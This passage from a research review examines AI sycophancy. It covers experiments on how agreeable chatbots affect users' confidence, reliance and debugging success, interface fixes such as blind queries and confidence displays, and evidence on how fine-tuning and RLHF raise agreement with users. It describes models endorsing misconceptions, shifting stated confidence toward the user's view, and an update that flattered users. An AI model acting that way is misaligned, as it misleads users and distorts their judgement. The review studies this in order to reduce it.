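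Other experiments also found that agreeableness had little effect on what people chose. In the moral dilemmas, people changed their choice in about three of 93 sessions (3.2%). Participants in Naveed and Fain's discussions changed their opinion rating about 37% of the time, with no significant difference between personas. These experiments were much smaller than Conlon and Schwardmann's and could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

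### Task success and reliance

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing appropriate reliance. Each of its 24 undergraduate participants tried to repair two machine-learning programs with four planted mistakes each, using a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Before each chat, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong.

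A separate model with access to the solutions listed any misconceptions in each of the student's messages. Both chatbots received this list. The sycophantic one was instructed to support the student's beliefs. The other was not told how to respond to misconceptions, and it usually corrected them. The two gave answers of similar quality to questions that contained no misconception.

Bo and colleagues then classified how the student had relied on the chatbot in each session. They counted it as over-reliance when a student brought a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on it.

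| | Sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of the session spent over-relying | 47.4% | 3% |

The programs did not improve significantly with the sycophantic chatbot. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots equally often and acted on their advice to a similar extent. They fared worse with the sycophantic one because the advice they followed was more often wrong.

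The Schemmer rates would miss this harm, because the student and the chatbot agreed. Bo and colleagues could count it because they looked at what the student believed, what the chatbot replied and what the student did next.

Before and after each chat, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot made their wrong beliefs more accurate, but the sycophantic one did not significantly improve them. Neither significantly changed beliefs that were already right. Sycophancy lowered a score that combined correctness and confidence by about 22 points but had no significant effect on the number of correct beliefs, so the difference was mainly in how strongly students held their beliefs.

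For frequent chatbot users, the same analysis offset about 17 of those 22 points. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did. Frequent users may have learned to discount agreement, but they may also differ in other ways, because neither experiment assigned how often people used chatbots.

One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received code for it and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said. Correction didn't always help. Another student insisted that a program wasn't overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work well on new data), ignored the correct explanation from the less sycophantic chatbot and later rated that chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

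Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy when asked to compare the chatbots. Some had noticed that one chatbot was less useful but blamed their own questions. Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly.

The size of the performance gap should be read with some caution, because there were only 24 students and their results varied enormously. Unlike ordinary assistants, the less sycophantic chatbot also received a list of misconceptions from a model that had the answers. An ordinary assistant just as inclined to correct students would sometimes miss their mistakes. The sycophantic chatbot gave worse advice as well as more agreement, so the experiment can't show what would happen if two assistants gave the same answers and differed only in how sure they sounded.

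In the pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved alike when students only asked what was wrong with the code, because the question revealed no belief to agree with. This supports the advice to ask before giving an opinion. Bo and colleagues had students write down their ideas first partly to keep the chatbots from behaving alike.

Agreeableness made no detectable difference to the quality of work in an easier task. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then revised them with feedback from one of the four personas. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. An AI grader's scores for the final emails differed by less than 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Most people can write a complaint without expert help, whereas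 the students debugging programs needed to be told when they were wrong.

### Trust and preference

People tend to trust and like an agreeable assistant more than one that opposes them. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them more often. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both were one-sided.

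People can trust a more reliable assistant less. Naveed and Fain tested their four personas on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers right, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one with 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%. Yet people rated the objective persona 0.52 points lower than the baseline for trust on a five-point scale, and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction.

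These people had discussed plastic bans and working hours with the objective persona but hadn't seen it resist a false claim, so they could observe its manner but not its advantage in accuracy. Its prompt told it to skip unnecessary praise and push back directly. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so they can't say whether people trusted it less because it disagreed or because it was blunt. The difference matters for design because a blunt tone is easy to soften, but people who dislike being contradicted will sometimes dislike any honest assistant.

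Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, did separate them. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adapted to the person's opinion, giving only arguments that supported it, and two always presented both sides. Within each pair, one version was complimentary and the other neutral in tone. People then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, from 1 to 7:

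| Tone | Adapted to the person's opinion | Always presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

An assistant that agreed with users seemed less genuine than a balanced one when it gave compliments, but more genuine when its tone was neutral. Sun and Wang conclude that neutral agreement can lead people to trust an assistant too much because it doesn't look like flattery. This would be a problem for user-dependent confidence, since "I'm 95% sure" contains no compliment to put a user on guard.

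The evidence for that conclusion is modest. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.033). The link to trust comes from a statistical model in which compliments affect trust through authenticity, and some of its interval estimates barely exclude zero. People also hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Compliments also made the assistant feel more like a social partner, which was associated with higher trust. People's attitudes toward the cars did not change significantly overall.

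People can also lose trust in a sycophantic assistant. In Carro (2024), *Flattering to Deceive*, 100 people worked on a task with a language model. People whose model endorsed factual errors chose to rely on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. This result differs from Cheng and colleagues' results, plausibly because people can sometimes recognise a factual error but may think a one-sided view of their own quarrel is fair.

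People can prefer an agreeable assistant to a disagreeable one without wanting more agreement than assistants already offer. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the baseline. But that baseline, like the default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, was already very agreeable. It matched users' stated views in 72% to 80% of answers on three sets of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral.

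In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again (p < 0.10), in a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. People did not ask for AI advice more often on the decisions where it pushed them further towards their leaning. The standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models from eight companies, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

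The preference data suggest that users' demand for agreement levels off at about the amount current assistants provide. If so, companies would gain little by making assistants more sycophantic but could lose approval by making them less so. This also makes approval ratings less useful as a training signal.

### Why the results differ

The experiments compared agreeable assistants with very different alternatives:

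| Experiment | Comparison | Result for the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Assistant that did not affirm the user | People surer that they were right, less willing to repair conflicts |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable assistant | More extreme and more certain attitudes |
| Ryu and colleagues | Assistant that gave both sides | Larger rise in confidence, few changed choices |
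| Bo and colleagues | Assistant that corrected misconceptions | More over-reliance, worse performance |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No assistant | Choices further from initial leanings, smaller errors |

Conlon and Schwardmann's data show how much the choice of comparison group matters. The standard chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03. If they had left out the group without a chat, they would have found only that extra sycophancy widened the gap by about 0.18 standard deviations, and their headline would have resembled those of Cheng and Rathje. However, they point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, only of models prompted to agree or disagree.

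The experiments mostly agree that more sycophancy leaves people closer to their initial view or more confident in it. They disagree about whether people would be better off with no assistant. This is a separate question, because a sycophantic assistant can be better than none and still much worse than the same assistant without the sycophancy. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the assistant that gave way to the user was more accurate than the user but less accurate than it would have been on its own.

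The assistant's knowledge may also matter. A chatbot can work out a tax bill or explain a lottery whatever the user believes, so it can add something useful even if it favours the user's view. When someone describes a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only that person's account. This difference loosely fits the contrast between the two experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar effects in moral decisions and in decisions without a correct answer, but none of their 30 tasks asked people to judge their own past behaviour.

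The outcomes also differ. Whether greater certainty helps or harms a person depends on whether they are right, and most of these experiments used questions that had no answers that could be checked. The results are less ambiguous where answers could be checked. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the standard one did and reduced errors less. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left students more attached to wrong ideas. Both results suggest that sycophancy weakens the link between how sure people are and whether they are right.

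### Confidence on its own

None of these experiments varied only how an assistant's stated confidence depends on the user. Bo and colleagues' chatbots gave different advice, Cheng and colleagues' gave different verdicts, and Naveed and Fain's personas differed in bluntness and praise as well as in how readily they expressed doubt. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI, confidence and reliance up to March 2026, describes no such experiment either. The closest is the card game with the recalibrated AI, but the adjustment there corrected the players' errors instead of flattering the players.

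A fairly simple direct test would have two groups of people answer a question and then see the same answer from an assistant. In one group, the assistant's stated confidence would depend only on the question. In the other, it would be ten points higher than in the first group when the assistant's answer matched the person's own and ten points lower when it didn't. If people agreed with the assistant about half the time, average confidence would be the same in both groups, so any difference in reliance would come from tying confidence to the user's answer.

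In the experiments with city photographs, people rejected more correct advice when the AI sounded less sure than it should have. An assistant that sounds less sure whenever it contradicts a user would probably cause similar under-reliance. Koch also describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. If an assistant's agreement makes users surer of themselves, they may therefore be less willing to listen the next time it disagrees.

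When the user and the assistant agree, an experiment that recorded only final answers might find no effect of higher AI confidence. In Cao and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, people almost never changed an answer that matched the AI's, so ten more points of confidence could hardly make them keep it more often. The extra confidence could still stop them from checking. To detect that, researchers would have to let people look things up and count how often they did so when they agreed with the assistant, particularly when both were wrong.

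## Interface changes that could restore appropriate reliance

A designer who can't retrain a model can still control what the model sees and what the user sees. Some interface changes hide the user's opinion from the assistant or show how it affects the answer, while others try to improve the user's judgement. In the table, "models only" means researchers have measured an effect on models' answers, so any benefit to users is an inference. "Inference" means the case for the change rests entirely on reasoning from other findings.

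| Design | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-view query | The assistant copies her answer | Models only | Delay |
| Assertions turned into questions | Confident phrasing attracts agreement | Models only | Less warmth, possible loss of meaning |
| Confidence before and after her message | She counts her own opinion twice | Inference | More to read |
| Reversed-view test | She can't tell copying from real agreement | Models only | Delay |
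| Separate track records | "70%" means different things for answers she favours and opposes | Inference | Recording opinions and outcomes |
| Own judgement first | She forgets what she thought before she asked | Part of many experiments with people | Extra step |
| Self-confidence calibration | She misjudges her own answers | Tested with people | Practice time or mental effort |
| Pauses and explanations matched to trust | She accepts or rejects advice out of habit | Tested with people | Waiting, reporting her trust |

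### Getting an answer before the assistant knows the user's view

A hidden-view query takes four steps:

1. The interface separates the user's message into her question, her evidence and her opinion.
2. It sends the question and the evidence to a fresh copy of the model.
3. It saves the copy's answer and confidence.
4. It shows them to the user, who can then discuss them with the assistant as usual.

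In the earlier yes-or-no example, this would again give the user an assistant that is right 80% of the time overall and 86% of the time when it agrees with her. The saved confidence is independent of her opinion, so she still has to combine the two.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested the idea on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to do the dishes. Every prompt contained both people's full accounts. Only the order and the labels changed, so each person was "me" in half of the prompts and "them" in the rest. Calling someone "me" raised GPT-4.1's support for that person by an average of 9.34 in log-odds, enough to take a probability from 1% to 99%. The average shift for Qwen2.5 7B was 16.10.

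Instructions didn't solve the problem. Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 in log-odds after each of three instructions, including one to ignore which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 overcorrected when told not to be sycophantic, and favoured the other person by 5.94.

The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that saw the two people identified only by random letters. Qwen adopted the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, which brought both much closer to the blind answers than any instruction had. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, though the model may have combined the verdict with a leaning it already had. An interface can avoid the problem by showing the user the blind copy's answer directly.

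The copy must actually be blind, because telling a model to ignore what it has seen can fail. In a related experiment on race and gender, researchers put a redacted version of a scenario into the conversation and told the model to answer as if it had never seen the original. GPT-4.1's answers then differed from its blind answers by an average of 7.25 in log-odds, compared with 3.85 when it was given no instruction. The doctors' version of GPT-4 described earlier similarly reproduced their diagnoses despite being told to analyse the case independently.

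Removing a user's opinion completely from a prompt takes more than opening a new chat. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and wrote queries to a blind copy of itself, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them. Users also reveal their views through the questions they ask. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in real chatbot conversations, found that people seeking treatment advice often asked leading questions, many of them about potentially inappropriate treatments. "Should I take antibiotics for this cold?" reveals a preference without stating a belief. An interface could ask for symptoms in one box and the user's own theory in another, and send only the symptoms, but the form would take more work to fill in.

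### Turning assertions into questions

Rewriting "I'm convinced it's Mercury" as "Is it Mercury?" removes the user's certainty but keeps the suggested answer. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this kind of rewriting. The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions that varied in certainty, the side they took, and whether they said "I" or "the user". They gave the questions and assertions, 440 prompts in all, to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three other signs of sycophancy.

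Responses to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than responses to questions, which showed almost none. Scores rose with the user's certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced". But most of the sycophancy was mild, with a median score of 1 across all conditions.

AISI then compared three remedies. In the one-step version, the model repeated the user's assertion as a question and answered that. In the two-step version, a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. A third group of replies came from a model told to answer "without being sycophantic". The published coefficients come from an ordered-logistic model, so the differences between them convert into odds:

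| Treatment of the assertion | Coefficient | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 1 |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step question | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The two-step version probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's assertion, so its input is close to a query that hides the user's view. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than the plain instruction.

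These numbers don't measure accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers. The graders were also models, and each conversation lasted one turn. AISI recommends the method to users as well as developers, since anyone can ask "Is X true?" instead of asserting X. Automatic rewriting is riskier because it can change what someone meant. A person who writes "I'm convinced nobody would miss me" needs a reply to that statement. If the system rewrites it as "Would anybody miss me?", a balanced answer could be harmful.

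### Showing confidence before and after the user's message

Even when an assistant has a good reason to change its confidence, the new figure can mislead a user who doesn't know that it takes her own opinion into account. A before-and-after display would show two running confidence figures, one without her opinion and one with it, and explain any change to either.

Suppose a gardener asks why the lower leaves of her tomato plant are turning yellow. The assistant says that she is overwatering it and is 60% confident. She then sends three more messages (the exchange and its figures are invented):

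| What she writes | Confidence without her opinion | Confidence with her opinion | Reason shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her question | 60% | 60% | – |
| That can't be right | 60% | 60% | No new information |
| She has grown tomatoes for years and thinks the plant lacks nitrogen | 60% | 43% | Growers like her say this twice as often when overwatering isn't the cause |
| The soil is dry two inches down | 20% | 11% | Dry soil is six times as common when overwatering isn't the cause |

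The odds of overwatering start at 3:2. Her opinion halves them to 3:4, and the dry soil then divides them by six to 3:24, a probability of 11%. Without her opinion, the dry soil lowers the odds from 3:2 to 3:12, a probability of 20%. She can use the 11% as it stands, or start from the 20% and add her own view.

If she had already felt the dry soil when she blamed nitrogen, the 11% includes the evidence of dryness twice, so the interface would have to ask what her opinion is based on.

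A sycophantic assistant's confidence might fall from 60% to 30% after the user's first objection. The display would show a drop without a reason, but the assistant could also make one up. The interface should therefore test what caused the drop by rerunning the conversation without the user's opinion and checking whether the confidence still changes. It should also run a version in which the user only asks again, because some models become less confident after any further message.

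The argument for this display is based on arithmetic, and the display could still fail in a test with users. Some people may ignore the extra column, and two percentages with an explanation after every message would be tiresome for a question about tomatoes. The display makes more sense for decisions about money or health.

### Checking whether the answer survives the opposite view

An interface could test whether the model's answer depends on the user's preference, so that she doesn't have to argue for the opposite view in a new chat. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) defines a procedure for everyday advice. The tester first asks a neutral question to find the position the model consistently takes, then asks again while stating a preference for the opposite position, without adding any argument or information. If the model switches to the preferred position, the stated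 preference caused the change.

Testing whether a model agrees with only one side of a question can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and rejected the reverse claim about as often, so it had a stable preference for books. On seven other topics, including tea versus coffee, it agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93.2%.

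*SWAY* turns the comparison into a score. For a given position, such as "yes" on a debate question, the score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{model takes the position} \mid \text{user favours it}) + \tau}{P(\text{model takes the position} \mid \text{user opposes it}) + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that says "yes" 80% of the time to users who favour "yes" and 40% of the time to those who oppose it scores 0.30. A model that ignores the user's view scores zero. The highest score in the study was 5.97, for Mistral Large 3 on choosing the better of two written answers. With the study's $\tau$ of one millionth, this means that it chose an answer about 93% of the time when a firm command favoured it and never when the command opposed it.

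A single pair of runs isn't enough to show whether a user's beliefs changed the model's answer to her question. If the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, regardless of what she believes, two runs will differ 32% of the time by chance. The interface would need several runs under each condition, which adds cost and delay. A difference also isn't always a fault, since some users' opinions are real evidence.

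An alternative that takes less computation is to have the model consider the opposite view within a single reply. *SWAY* tried this with ten worked examples in which the model wrote down what the user had suggested, what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would say on general knowledge alone. On debate questions, this brought most models' scores close to zero. When the user's remarks were firmly worded, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to move away from the user's view, did so even more, reaching −0.37. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made some models worse.

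This seems to conflict with Christian and Mazor's finding that models can't simulate not knowing something they know. The worked examples may have helped, but the two studies also measured different things. *SWAY*'s score compares average answers across 500 questions. In the race and gender experiment, the failed redaction also removed the detectable average bias, but it moved individual answers further from the blind ones. An interface that tells one user about one answer therefore needs separate runs.

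### Errors that rerunning can't remove

A hidden-view query removes the user's influence but not the model's own errors. For one small model, Tran found that asking again in a fresh chat corrected none of the 81 wrong answers that the model had kept when the question was repeated once.

An error that a model makes regardless of the user's opinion would pass all the checks described so far. For example, a model might wrongly name Mercury as the hottest planet in response to a blind query, a neutral question and a user who argues for Venus. An interface that then displayed "this answer doesn't depend on your opinion" would be correct, but the user could easily read it as "this answer is right" and stop checking. The interface should state only that the user's opinion didn't produce the answer, and ideally link to a source outside the model. Using several different models would help only where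 they don't share the error.

### Track records for agreement and disagreement

A track record can reveal persistent errors because it compares answers with outcomes. To be useful here, it must separate answers the user had favoured from those she had opposed. In the earlier example of answers given at 70% confidence, a combined record would show 70% correct and look perfectly calibrated, while a split one would show 50% correct for the first group and 90% for the second.

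The interface would record the user's opinion before each answer, save the assistant's answer and confidence, and add the outcome once it is known. It could then show the relevant record next to each new answer, such as "At this confidence, when you already agreed, I was right 25 times out of 50." This way, users would not have to find out and remember past outcomes to learn the pattern themselves.

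People respond to an assistant's past accuracy. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn. Drivers' trust in the tool depended on how accurate they thought its estimates had been. Showing a range of possible earnings also raised trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by making errors more visible. The study measured trust and willingness to rely, so it doesn't show that drivers became better at spotting bad estimates. It also didn't break down the tool's past accuracy by what drivers had expected.

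The main obstacle to showing users how often answers prove correct is collecting enough data. Estimating a 50% success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 answers with known outcomes, all at one level of confidence and for one kind of opinion. A hospital or a forecasting team might collect that many, but someone asking about a quarrel with a sister won't. Pooling many users' results would be faster, though the average could mislead users whose opinions are much more or less accurate than average. Records also become outdated when the model or the user's subject changes.

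### Helping users judge their own answers

A split track record works only if the interface records the user's judgement before showing her the answer. This record also shows her whether she reached the answer independently or took it from the assistant. Papantonis and Belle, for example, asked 112 people for a prediction and a confidence rating before showing them a model's prediction. In a chat, the interface must keep the user's judgement out of the conversation, where the assistant could copy it.

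Knowing how sure she was doesn't help much if that confidence is misplaced. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways to calibrate it. The task was to predict from eight personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In an experiment without an AI, 241 people worked normally or used one of these methods:

- **Think the opposite.** Before rating their confidence, people named details that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
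- **Bet.** They could stake up to ten coins on each prediction, and the coins became a small bonus.
- **Feedback.** They first made 20 practice predictions, learned after each whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and then saw a summary chart.

All three groups predicted more accurately than the control group, but only thinking the opposite and feedback improved calibration. People in the control group had the worst calibration, yet rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in those two groups did. Thinking the opposite was the most mentally demanding.

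Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with 117 people who also received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Under-reliance fell, but over-reliance didn't. The fall is limited evidence of better reliance, because the study counted any wrong final answer after correct advice as under-reliance, and people who had practised with feedback were already better at the task before they saw the advice, at 78% accuracy. The advice didn't significantly improve their accuracy. They also didn't do significantly better on the cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, which best test whether someone knows whose answer to choose.

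Feedback made people more likely to follow the AI when it was more confident than they were, and to follow their own judgment when they were more confident. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Feedback could therefore backfire if an assistant sounds too unsure whenever it contradicts users, because they would keep more of their own wrong answers. Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before they calibrate the user. For a chat assistant, designers should check calibration separately for users who agree with it and users who disagree.

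### Adapting to the user's trust

Designers can also make people pause at critical moments. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks and disclaimers among the ways to do this. Constant interruptions are annoying, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried intervening only when a user's trust was very low or very high.

People in the experiments worked through 30 problems, either science questions or, for doctors, diagnoses. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The next recommendation came with an explanation supporting it if their trust was below 5, and with reasons it might be wrong if their trust was above 8.

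The results cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Always showing either kind of explanation worked less well and sometimes did harm. A ten-second pause before the final decision also helped people with high trust. A ten-second message that "the AI is thinking" did not help people with low trust. The message was also false, because the AI did no extra thinking.

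The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 30 people per group. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with the adaptive version and 56.4% without it, and under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with it and 65.1% without it.

A chat assistant would struggle to reproduce this. The experiment asked for a trust rating after every problem, and trust inferred from the interaction correlated only moderately with what people reported. The design also doesn't help when the assistant has copied a user's mistake, since there is no disagreement to resolve.

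Choosing explanations to counter each user's inclination is deliberate user-dependence, so it resembles the fault it is meant to correct. A trusting user and a sceptic can get the same answer at "85%", but the trusting user sees only doubts and the sceptic sees only supporting reasons. Unlike sycophancy, this leaves the answer and the number unchanged and pushes against the user's inclination. Whether it helps depends on how confident each user ends up. Suppose the trusting user would have read "85%" as near certainty and the sceptic would have read it as a coin toss. If the explanations bring both close to 85%, they have corrected those readings. If the trusting user drops to 60% and the sceptic rises to 95%, the trusting user now has too little confidence in the answer and the sceptic has too much.

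A designer can check whether users' trust is appropriate by asking them how likely they think an answer is to be right, then comparing their estimates with the assistant's accuracy at each level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust isn't necessarily a mistake if the AI is much more accurate than the user. They also warn that a system that tracks trust could manipulate people, and they recommend telling users about the system. A company that wanted more usage could show explanations that support the AI's answer and leave out reasons to doubt it.

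Users may not choose these designs if they are optional. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose among response styles in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. If users had to click a button to see a hidden-view answer, those who clicked would probably be people who already doubt the assistant. To reach other users, a designer would have to show the answer by default, at least for questions where a mistake could have serious consequences.

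## Training and recalibration methods

Interface changes leave the model as sycophantic as before. Developers can also correct its confidence figures before users see them, or retrain the model so that it produces more accurate ones. Which kind of retraining would help depends partly on what causes the sycophancy.

### How approval can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chat assistant in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Supervised fine-tuning* then teaches it to imitate examples of good replies. In *preference training*, people or other AI models choose between pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Often a separate *preference model* learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward for training the assistant.

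Training on human preferences rewards agreement if people tend to choose replies that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 label the replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

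The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Optimising replies for these scores had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while others decreased when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

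OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after release. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

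Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI concluded that it needed to test whether its models met its written goals. It said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and let behaviour problems block a launch.

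Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version, training changes the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards it. Suppose that every reply either endorses a user's false belief or corrects it, and that endorsements earn one point more. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e^{\beta}$. A model that used to endorse the belief 20% of the time will do so 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% of the time at $\beta = 2$. A model that used to endorse it 1% of the time only reaches 2.7% at $\beta = 1$.

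In practice, rewards vary among replies of the same kind. Under light training, sycophancy grows if endorsements receive higher rewards on average, but under heavy training, a few endorsements with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it. The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising sycophancy above its starting level, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the model.

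### Sycophancy before preference training

That starting level may be high. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One of their tests scored advice for emotional validation, for avoiding direct guidance and for accepting the user's framing of the problem:

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
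|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one test, the largest increase for OLMo 3 came from a later stage of training that rewards answers a program can verify.

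This evidence doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models could have learned a habit from them that began with human approval.

The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from different training stages on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already moved towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But pretrained models mostly kept their answer when the user merely objected to it, and every model with later training dropped it more often. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models often abandoned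 correct answers. This may be because their simulated users argued back more forcefully over several rounds and the models answered in their own words.

Preference data favor agreeable replies only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and rejected replies in three public datasets. The chosen reply was more often the agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference occurred where the user was right. When the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 points in a dataset of votes from users of a public website and −2.3 in one that sampled people across five countries to study differences in values. How a developer collects the comparisons therefore affects how strongly the data favor agreement.

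AI judges can also push models towards agreeing with users who are wrong. In one study, researchers asked Claude to write grading criteria for "social harmony", and the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama using criteria for 20 such values. It wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the three-point gap isn't an estimate of the effect in ordinary training.

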